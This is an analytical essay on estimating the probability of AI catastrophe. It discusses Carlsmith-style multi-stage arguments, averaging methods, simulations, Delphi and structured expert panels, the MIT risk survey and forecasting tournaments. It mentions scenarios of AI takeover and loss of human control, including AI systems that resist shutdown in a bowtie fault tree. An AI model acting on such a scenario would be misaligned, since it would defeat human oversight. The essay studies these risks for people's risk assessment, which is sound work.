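Here p₁ is the chance of transformative AI, p₂ the chance that it takes over, p₃ the chance that its goals are badly matched to human interests, and p₄ the chance that a better-matched system still can't be corrected. If all four are 50%, the route through badly matched goals (p₁p₂p₃) has a probability of 12.5%, and the route through a better-matched system that can't be corrected (p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄) adds 6.25%. Leaving out the second route would understate the total risk by a third.

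Estimates can also be biased upward. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* points out that a long list of alternative routes can inflate an estimate just as a long list of stages can shrink it. Ten mutually exclusive routes at 3% each add up to 30%, and few people feel comfortable giving a route they have just read about much less than 3%. Detail can also make a story more convincing when it should make it less so. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983, professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US–Soviet relations than a similar group gave to the break alone. Carlsmith had a related worry about his own argument, which felt to him like a very specific way for things to go. Most of the people he discussed it with were also already concerned about AI.

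The multiple-stage objection has critics. Yudkowsky had also criticized the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, that he had considered other routes and found them much less likely, and that he wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. His last point seems fair, since Yudkowsky chose the Trump forecast after it had gone wrong, and a commenter recalled that the best participants in a forecasting tournament used the method all the time. Carlsmith adds that some outcomes do need many things to happen, and that estimating the conclusion directly can hide this.

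A 2022 survey gives a rough idea of how much difference the stages make. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by a health economist writing as Froolow, 42 readers of forums interested in AI risk assumed that someone invents AGI and gave probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's. They also directly estimated the chance that AGI escapes human control and causes an existential catastrophe. The average answers for the six steps multiply to 18.7%, while the average direct estimate was 23.2%. For the 14 people who described themselves as at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. Splitting the question lowered the answer, as Yudkowsky would expect, but only by a fifth to a quarter. The same people answered both kinds of question, so some may have tried to make their answers agree.

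### Means, medians and "Dissolving" AI risk

Froolow's headline figure, 1.6%, was far lower than any of these. The method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why such a large galaxy shows no sign of other civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for the first step, another's for the second and so on, multiplies all six, and repeats this 5,000 times. Just over half the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 were 50% or more.

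Low answers affect a product more than high ones do. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves the result unchanged. If people's answers range from below 1% to nearly 100%, most random combinations of them will include at least one low answer.

An example with two steps shows what this does to an average. The probability of each step is either 10% or 90%, with equal chances, and the two steps are unrelated. In 400 worlds like this, the results would typically be:

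| Number of worlds | Probabilities of the two steps | Risk in each world | Expected catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% and 90% | 81% | 81 |
| 200 | one at 90%, one at 10% | 9% | 18 |
| 100 | 10% and 10% | 1% | 1 |

The median risk is 9%, but 100 of the 400 worlds (25%) end in catastrophe. This 25% is the arithmetic mean of the risks, and it equals the 50% × 50% that someone would get by ignoring the uncertainty. If the possible values are 1% and 99% instead, the median falls to about 1% but the mean is still 25%. Greater uncertainty lowers the risk in the typical world and raises it in the worst worlds, while the expected number of catastrophes stays the same.

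Froolow's 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, not a median or an arithmetic mean. To calculate it, an analyst converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability. In the example above, this gives about 12.5%, half the actual share of catastrophes. The arithmetic mean in Froolow's simulation was 9.65%, six times the headline figure. Multiplying the arithmetic means of the six steps gives 9.74%, so the 5,000 random draws barely changed the arithmetic mean. The 18.7% from the survey is higher because Froolow averaged the answers for each step using the geometric mean of odds, which gives extra weight to answers very close to 100%.

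The right average depends on what the spread of numbers represents. The geometric mean of odds has done well in tests of pooling different people's forecasts of the same event. But when the numbers describe different ways the world might be, the rules of probability require the arithmetic mean, as the count of 400 worlds shows. Froolow presents the results as a set of mostly low-risk worlds, and on that reading the best single estimate from the simulation is 9.65%.

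Even that figure depends on mixing different people's answers. Someone who thinks AI will be hard to align with human goals may also think it will be hard to contain, and drawing each step's probability from a different person removes this correlation. When Froolow kept each respondent's six answers together, the arithmetic mean rose to about 17.3% and the geometric mean of odds to about 2.3%.

Froolow replied to critics that no single average matters much, because the best policy for a low-risk world differs from the best policy for a high-risk one. The essay's author compared this to a house that has either a 1% or a 50% chance of fire each year, depending on which electrician wired it. The owner would do better to find out who did the wiring than to insure the house based on the average risk. This is good advice if the spread in risk estimates reflects a fact that someone could discover,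 but one reader objected that the survey cannot show whether it does. A respondent who thinks survival depends on a coin toss in 2040 and one who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 99% will both answer 50%, though only the second could benefit from more research.

### Simulating opinions

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model. Users set the six probabilities with sliders and compare them with the answers of reviewers whom Open Philanthropy asked to assess his report. They can also give weight to broader considerations, such as how often past predictions of disaster came true, and replace any single probability with a range. As the ranges around Carlsmith's figures widen, the median result falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly moves. The article explains this with an equation for two uncertain quantities:

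E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y)

E stands for the arithmetic mean, and the covariance, cov(x, y), is positive when x and y tend to be high together. If the quantities are unrelated, the covariance is zero, so the mean of the product equals the product of the means, however wide the ranges are. If the same beliefs raise or lower several steps together, the mean of the product is higher than the product of the means. This is why keeping each person's answers together raised Froolow's result.

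The article also explains why the method works better for the Fermi paradox. The question there is whether the number of other civilisations is below one, and wider ranges make very low numbers more likely. The chance of a catastrophe, by contrast, is a mean, which wider ranges do not change.

The same uncertainty can make catastrophe look almost certain, rather than unlikely, when the argument multiplies the probabilities of steps needed for survival. Some researchers, such as Nate Soares, think humanity will survive only if several things go right. If survival needs two successes, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, the median chance of survival is 9% and the median risk is 91%. The mean risk is 75%, the same as if each success had a known probability of 50%.

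The interactive model samples a probability for each step separately, which can produce simulated experts quite unlike the real ones. It gives a median of 9.15% for the reviewers, but the curve it fits to their answers implies that half of experts would put the risk below 1%.

A bowtie model from June 2026 follows engineering practice more closely. A bowtie diagram joins a fault tree to an event tree at one central event, which here is the loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070. This is broader than Carlsmith's event, since people might regain control. The fault tree has six threats, such as AI systems that improve themselves or resist being shut down, each with two or three barriers in its way. For each threat, the model multiplies a starting probability, typically between 5% and 30%, by the chance that each barrier fails, typically between 30% and 80%, and then adds the six results.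 Over 1,000 random draws from ranges based on expert opinion, the median total was 12.8%, and 90% of the totals lay between 11.3% and 14.4%.

That interval is much too narrow to reflect the actual uncertainty. One expert survey that the model draws on gave a range of 10% to 80% for similar scenarios. The simulation samples every input independently, so high values for some threats tend to offset low values for others, and the errors largely cancel. But experts who underestimate one threat may well underestimate the others. In the model's sensitivity test, moving all six starting probabilities together to the bottom or top of their ranges gave 8.2% or 17.9%, both well outside the 90% interval.

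On the right-hand side of the diagram, the model gives an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale if people lose control, which is presented as a sign that later safeguards would limit the harm. But the formula has already multiplied each consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control, so the score is low mostly because loss of control is unlikely in the model. Dividing by that chance gives about 14.5, which is off the scale because the model adds up six consequences that can happen together.

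Random draws add no evidence about AI when every input is an opinion. The bowtie model's agreement with expert surveys is also weak support for it, because its inputs came from similar experts. A simulation can still show what a set of opinions implies and which of them affect the result most. In the bowtie model, changing all the starting probabilities moved the result by 36% to 40%, changing the reliability of alignment techniques moved it by about 10%, and changing access controls moved it by about 4%. This ranking partly reflects how the diagram was drawn, since alignment techniques appear under three threats and access controls under one.

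### Locating disagreement

Splitting an argument into steps is more useful for finding where people disagree than for measuring the risk. In Froolow's survey, the experts and the whole group differed most on whether a misbehaving AI would disempower nearly everyone, which the experts put at 75.9% and the whole group at 57.0%. Froolow thought this step explained almost all of the gap between their totals, but by the survey's averages it explains about 60%. Evidence on containing such a system would still do more to settle the disagreement than evidence on, for example, the incentives to build AGI, where both groups' estimates were above 95%.

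This method works only if people accept how the argument is divided into steps. Some of Carlsmith's reviewers left parts of his list blank because they did not want to divide the question his way. Participants at a workshop on the interactive model found that his third premise combined how likely someone is to build a dangerous system with how hard it is to build a safe one. They also thought that a stage involving a trillion dollars of damage did not fit well with a takeover by quiet manipulation. Two people can give such a premise the same probability while disagreeing about what it means.

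One careful person can move the product of the probabilities from 1% to 40%, so it is too imprecise to guide a choice that depends on whether the risk is 3% or 10%. It is more useful for testing extreme views. Anyone who accepts Carlsmith's premises as the only route to catastrophe and puts the total below one in a million must give at least one premise less than 10%, and a critic can ask which one and why. Under the same assumption, a total above 90% requires giving every premise more than 90%.

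## Delphi panels and structured expert judgement

When one person's judgement is as unstable as Carlsmith's, an obvious remedy is to ask more people, under rules that keep them from misleading one another. The Delphi method is the best-known set of such rules.

### How a Delphi study runs

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. The organisers choose a panel and write questions with numerical answers, such as the probability that attackers using AI will shut down a national power grid by 2030. In the first round each expert answers alone and anonymously, usually with a written reason. The organisers then send everyone a summary, typically the median, the range that contains the middle half of the answers, and the main arguments without names. In the second round the experts can keep or change their answers. The rounds continue until the answers settle or the panel reaches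 a planned limit, and the organisers report the median or mean of the final answers.

Each rule is meant to correct a fault of ordinary meetings. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, observed that the person who talks most has a large influence on a group's opinion, although how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Anonymity removes that advantage. Written feedback keeps out remarks that serve people's own interests rather than the problem. The organisers calculate the group's answer, so nobody has to pretend to agree, and the answer of an expert who still dissents in the last round counts as much as anyone else's.

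A one-off survey can also be anonymous, but it gives participants no feedback. If two people understand "catastrophe" differently, the survey averages their answers anyway. In a Delphi study, they may discover the misunderstanding when they read each other's reasons. However, answers after the first round are no longer independent.

### IDEA and Cooke's method

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) restores discussion among experts. Hemming describes the process in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*. Experts first study the problem alone and give a private estimate. They then see the group's estimates, discuss them with a facilitator and make a second private estimate, which the organisers combine with the others. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* calls this a modified Delphi procedure.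 For each question, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. The discussion is meant to clarify wording and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree.

Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, adds test questions from the experts' own field to which the organisers know the answers or soon will. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe this as treating each expert as a statistical hypothesis. Suppose an expert gives ten ranges, each meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value, and only four of them do. If the ranges were as reliable as intended, a result this bad would happen only about once in 7,000 tries, so the expert gets a very low score for accuracy. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because someone who always answers "between zero and a billion" would be accurate but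 useless. The two scores together determine how much weight each expert gets in the final estimate, as Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. Scientists used the method to advise on the long eruption that began on the Caribbean island of Montserrat in 1995.

There is no settled way to choose between these procedures. Soares, Colson and colleagues found no guidance that prescribed a choice for healthcare decisions, and instead compared five protocols in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*.

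### Evidence that the procedures work

Dalkey's team ran some of the earliest tests in 1968. They paid students, mostly from UCLA, to estimate facts from almanacs, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. Answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. Between the first and second rounds, the group's median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, moved further away on 51 and stayed the same on 80. In a smaller test, groups that used questionnaires beat groups that met face to face on 13 questions out of 20, a margin that could easily be due to chance.

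A group's estimate can improve without anyone learning anything new. Dalkey found that people who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than people who changed them. Suppose the true value is 100. Two people who know something about the subject say 90 and 110 and keep those answers, while three people who are guessing say 200, 300 and 400. The mean is 220. If each guesser moves halfway towards that mean, their answers become 210, 260 and 310, and the new mean is 196, which is closer to the true value because the people who didn't move knew more. But if those two were only stubborn and the true value is 300, the same revisions make the group's estimate worse.

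Later experiments mostly favoured Delphi. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, found that Delphi groups beat a simple statistical combination of separate estimates in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, they won in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. They had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. These counts don't show how large the improvements were. Rowe and Wright also warned that laboratory versions differ from real Delphi studies in how much the panellists know and what feedback they get, and thought that a well-run study might do better. The *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* adds that there are few validation studies, and that they often omit the conditions needed to work out which parts of the method help.

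Researchers have tested the other two methods on working specialists as well as students. In a trial of IDEA, 76 people with varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef made estimates about 14 future events there. Group estimates almost always beat individual ones, and the second round improved them further. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke examined 33 applications of Cooke's method from 2006 to 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, but combinations weighted by performance were more accurate and more informative than equally weighted ones. Performance weighting did better in 32 of the 33 applications when the same questions both set the weights and tested them. Reusing the questions makes the method look more accurate than it is, and the weighted combinations lose some accuracy when researchers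 test them on different questions.

All of this evidence comes from questions with checkable answers. It is a good reason to prefer a structured panel to an informal meeting when estimating, for example, how often a filter on dangerous requests will fail. It gives much weaker support for using a panel to estimate the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe, because nobody knows whether the people who don't change their estimates on that question are the ones who know more.

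### The MIT-led panel of 272 experts

In June 2026, a team led from MIT published a Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The team asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk from the MIT AI Risk Repository, ranging from unfair discrimination to AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

The team recruited experts from a database of conference attendees and published authors, through referrals and professional networks, and through a public self-nomination form. Panellists needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Of the 826 people invited from the database or by referral, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Among panellists who gave a region, 79% were from Europe or North America.

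The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. After the first round, experts saw charts of the group's answers and anonymous reasons for them. The team also pre-filled each expert's own earlier answers, which the expert could revise. In total, 214 people (79%) finished all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

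For each risk, every expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030. They did this for two scenarios: "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new safeguards specific to AI, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team then averaged the answers, giving every expert equal weight, and did not use the test questions that Cooke's method requires.

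The five risks with the highest average severity had these probabilities of a catastrophic outcome:

| Risk | Raters | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
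| False or misleading information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Their average severities all lay between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their ranking means very little. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%. The team deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short and accepts that experts may have imagined different policies, so the difference between the scenarios doesn't measure the effect of any particular policy.

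The experts also rated AI users and affected members of the public as the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility for acting to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. When all 272 experts could choose up to three top concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first but got only 26.8%.

Saeri and colleagues report that experts diverged sharply on the probability of catastrophe, and an average can hide such disagreement. If eight out of ten experts say 5% and two say 85%, the mean is 21%, although the median is 5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 12%. A mean near 21% might therefore reflect moderate worry across the panel or great worry among a minority, and the two cases call for different follow-up questions.

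### What counted as a catastrophe

A harm reached the study's top level if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. US government agencies usually value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they weigh new regulations. At that rate, $100 billion equals fewer than 10,000 deaths, so the financial threshold is over a hundred times lower than the death threshold. Hurricane Katrina, which killed fewer than 2,000 people, would have qualified on cost alone. One of the scale's examples for infrastructure is "multiple countries without power". Read literally, that would include the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which lasted less than a day in most places.

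Experts' estimates also depend on whether they count accumulated losses. The team raised the threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test with six experts, partly because some AI-related risks already cause more damage than that each year. One panellist, writing about discrimination by AI systems, thought it would be hard to keep the cost under $20 billion a year with pragmatic measures. Over five years, that adds up to $100 billion. An expert who counts such steady losses as a catastrophe will give a far higher probability than one who imagines a single disaster.

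Saeri and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They note that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to picture, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They argue that comparing 24 very different risks requires a common scale, and that agreeing on a better one would take another Delphi study. That is reasonable if the aim is to decide which risks deserve attention first, but readers cannot work out the probability of a million deaths from the published averages. For example, if nine-tenths of the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks came from financial damage, about 2% would remain for all other kinds of harm.

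The mixed threshold also makes the results hard to compare with other forecasts. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, and cite a question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That question's death threshold is a thousandth of theirs. Forecasters in tournaments such as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for catastrophes on the scale of 800 million deaths.

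A further ambiguity, raised by one panellist, is whether "harm" meant all harm involving AI or only the extra harm compared with a world without AI. A reader of the announcement, *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk. If the answer is very little, the panel may have been estimating how often large disasters happen in a world where AI is involved in nearly everything. The team could test this by asking some panellists about the same harms without mentioning AI.

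### Eighteen risks at 10%

Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability that at least one catastrophe will happen, and the individual figures leave it wide open. If 18 risks each have a 10% chance and are independent, the probability of at least one in five years is:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

If all 18 risks would happen together or not at all, the probability of at least one is 10%. If they partly overlap, the probability is in between. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the next five years go badly, and each risk then has a 42% chance, and an 80% chance that they go well, and each then has a 2% chance. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the probability of at least one is now about 44%.

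The panel's actual figures raise the lower limit, since the total cannot be smaller than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. If the risks are independent, the upper figure also rises above 90%. With pragmatic mitigations, the range would be 12% to about 80%. Someone could therefore accept every individual estimate and believe either that a catastrophe by 2030 is fairly unlikely or that it is almost certain.

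In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer a high probability of at least one catastrophe, because they did not assess the joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. The warning is correct, and there are good reasons to expect a lot of overlap. They note that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Competition between developers is more a cause of other catastrophes than a separate one. But the study still lacks an estimate of the overall probability, which one more question about the chance of any AI catastrophe by 2030 would have provided. That question would also have tested whether the individual answers were plausible, because an expert who put 10% on each of many risks but only 15% on the total would have had to explain the overlap or revise an answer.

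Without that check, the headline is easy to misread. MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that 18 risk domains "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. The paper describes the figures more carefully, as summaries of what experts believe rather than calibrated frequencies.

### Selection, shared sources and convergence

People who work on AI risk may have chosen that work because they were already worried. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may also be more worried than other experts. Suppose the 163 people who accepted an invitation gave a risk an average probability of 20%, and the 663 others would have given it 5%. The average for everyone invited would then be about 8%. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters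 with good records do, but they chose specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that generalists lack.

This reply works better for the ranking of the risks than for their absolute size. If all specialists overstate the risks in their own field by about the same amount, the ranking is unaffected. However, different people rated different risks, and the 34 who rated environmental harm may differ from the 125 who claimed expertise in AI misalignment in more than their knowledge. The list of top concerns is a useful check because everyone chose from the same 24 risks. Power centralisation came near the top of both rankings, as did weapons and cyberattacks. Overreliance on AI was eighth among top concerns but twentieth by severity, so its position depends heavily on who is asked and how.

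A large panel also contains less information than its size suggests if its members rely on the same reports. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, a panel of n experts is worth only this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, 120 experts provide about as much information as 3.3 independent ones, and ten provide about as much as 2.7, so recruiting the other 110 would add very little. The intervals in the table show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how large an error those experts might share.

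People who have read the same sound evidence ought to agree, so sharing a source is not always a fault. The written reasons in a Delphi study can help organisers judge whether the shared evidence is sound. If most of a panel cites one experiment, the organisers can check that experiment, which is more useful than adding a hundred people who have also read about it.

Rounds of feedback can also create agreement. Dalkey found that the "pull of the median" on people's revisions was much stronger than the pull of the true answer. The spread of answers shrank by more than the improvement in accuracy justified, so second-round agreement made groups look more reliable than they were. In one experiment, answers were most accurate in the second round, then became less accurate. Giving people one another's reasons did not help either, but the participants were students estimating almanac facts, and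 they may have had few good reasons to share.

Defenders of the method can reply that it doesn't aim for convergence. Saeri and colleagues tested for consensus on the ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, but for severity they reported the whole distribution, and panellists still disagreed sharply about catastrophe after three rounds. Some panellists also resisted the majority. One called it "wrong-headed" to hold model developers mainly responsible for security flaws. A simple safeguard is to publish the first-round answers beside the final ones and note any new evidence that came in between. If the spread halves and nobody has cited new evidence, readers should trust the first-round spread more than the final one.

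### Simulated panels

A three-round Delphi study usually takes three or four months, which is a long time in AI. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tried to cut this to minutes by replacing the experts with language models. They gave one model five roles, including a malware analyst, a defensive security specialist and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert makes an estimate and explains it. Another copy of the model summarises the answers without attributing them, then the simulated experts revise their estimates, and the mean becomes the final estimate.

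To check the estimates against known answers, Lorenz and Fritz used three benchmarks that measure how well AI agents find or exploit security flaws. They hid one agent's success rate and asked the panel to predict it from a description of the agent and the other agents' results. The correlation between predicted and actual success rates ranged from 0.87 to 0.95 for the two models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. On one benchmark, the correlation was near zero or negative when they removed the names and descriptions, and rose above 0.85 when they restored them. This is good evidence that the models used relevant information rather than only continuing a pattern of numbers.

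Predicted probabilities can correlate highly with the true ones and still be wrong. If the true success rates are 10%, 20% and 30% and a panel predicts 5%, 10% and 15%, the correlation is 1, although every prediction is half the true rate. The simulated panels also did well partly because the structure of the tasks made prediction easier. On the benchmark with three types of task, predicting the average for each type gave a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.92 and 0.94 for the panels.

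Lorenz and Fritz also compared their panels with two groups of cybersecurity experts whom researchers including Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, had consulted in 2025. The panels and the experts estimated how likely an attacker is to develop working malware with help from AI systems of various abilities. The two human groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1 differed from the first group by only 5.0. GPT-5.1 must therefore have differed from the second group by at least 11.6 points, and nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The largest gap between models and humans was on a task that the human experts had flagged as easier than its recorded solving time suggested. The models put the risk at 51% to 61%, against 30% to 39% for the humans, perhaps because they relied on the recorded time to judge the task's difficulty.

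The five roles seem to have added little variety. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced them all with copies of a superforecaster, a generalist with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, the estimates moved by only two or three points. They concluded that the Delphi structure matters more than the roles. Another explanation is that every role draws on the same model's knowledge. If so, the five roles share nearly all their errors, and their agreement is little better evidence than a single answer.

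The panel's success at predicting benchmark results may not carry over to catastrophes. To predict a hidden success rate, the panel had up to 15 other agents' results on the same tasks, and an agent usually scores between a weaker one and a stronger one. There is no comparable set of AI catastrophes with known frequencies. Real attackers also face defenders who respond, which a fixed set of tasks leaves out. Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge this gap and suggest using simulated panels to supplement human experts, especially on the less critical parts of a risk model.

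A simulated panel might be most useful for questions that would exhaust a human one. An analyst could remove one piece of evidence at a time and rerun the panel to see which pieces the model's estimate of catastrophe risk depends on. Human experts cannot forget evidence they have read, but each rerun can use fresh copies of the model that were not given it. The analyst could then have human experts check the most influential evidence first.

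## What forecasting records say about catastrophe probabilities

Lorenz and Fritz could check their simulated panels against existing benchmark results, but a probability of AI catastrophe is needed before anyone can check it that way.

Forecasting researchers normally judge forecasters on many questions. One measure is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Another is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

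A single unlikely event gives almost no information of this kind. If one person puts AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3% and another at 0.38%, they score 0.0009 and 0.00001 if humanity survives, and nobody will be there to score them if it doesn't. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) concludes that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback comes slowly and good proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. Old long-range forecasts are of limited help because many were too vague to judge, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out.

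The evidence for trusting a catastrophe probability therefore has to be indirect. A forecaster might have a good record on shorter-term questions, if that skill carries over. Well-informed people who disagree might converge after sharing what they know. Failing that, forecasters might be able to calculate the probability from past cases or a tested theory.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

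The Forecasting Research Institute looked for the first two kinds of evidence in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They gave probabilities for events by dates ranging from 2024 to 2100 and explained their reasons. Unlike members of a typical Delphi panel, they argued with one another directly and could earn money for performing well. Because the organisers couldn't yet score forecasts about 2100, they offered bonuses for persuasive reasons and for predicting other participants' forecasts.

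A catastrophe in this tournament meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. These were the median forecasts:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2.13%, about half their figure for a nuclear catastrophe. Superforecasters and domain experts disagreed more about AI than about any other risk.

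The organisers reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where they were unlikely to be shown wrong. In support of the second explanation, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. The first result is ambiguous, because someone who sincerely thinks AI becomes dangerous only above a certain level of ability would forecast the same way.

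There are also more ordinary explanations. Some participants who commented on the announcement recalled that replies in the written threads could take more than a week. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement.

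Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates. This is only weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, because people often assume that others think as they do, and those whose views are common in the group can predict others' forecasts well just by assuming this.

The form of the question may matter more than any of this. In a separate survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. The institute then gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median answer fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes the drop to anchoring, the influence of numbers people have just seen or have in mind.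 Asking for a percentage may pull answers up towards familiar figures between 1% and 99%, and the lightning example may pull them down.

The effect of question format is probably smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to small probabilities, but the institute didn't test them in its survey. If a change of format lowered the experts' median by only a factor of ten, it would fall from 3% to 0.3%, below the superforecasters' figure.

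### Scores on shorter questions

By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives these average probabilities for what actually happened in AI:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
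| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying each column gives a product about 65 times higher for the experts. If the four results were independent, this would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. But all four may reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. If the four count as one result, the experts' advantage is only about a factor of three.

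Both groups also overestimated progress in some technologies. Their median forecasts for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 were $4.50 and $3.50 per kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50. They expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both did far better than members of the public. But individual participants didn't beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate and may have slightly beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would also be correct about extinction in every year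 before it happened.

The institute found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-run risk, so these records can't yet show which estimates of catastrophe to trust. Skill may still matter, because 38 questions measure it poorly. If skill accounted for only a tenth of the variation in people's scores and luck for the rest, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and these beliefs would appear as about 0.13, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 169 people. More questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

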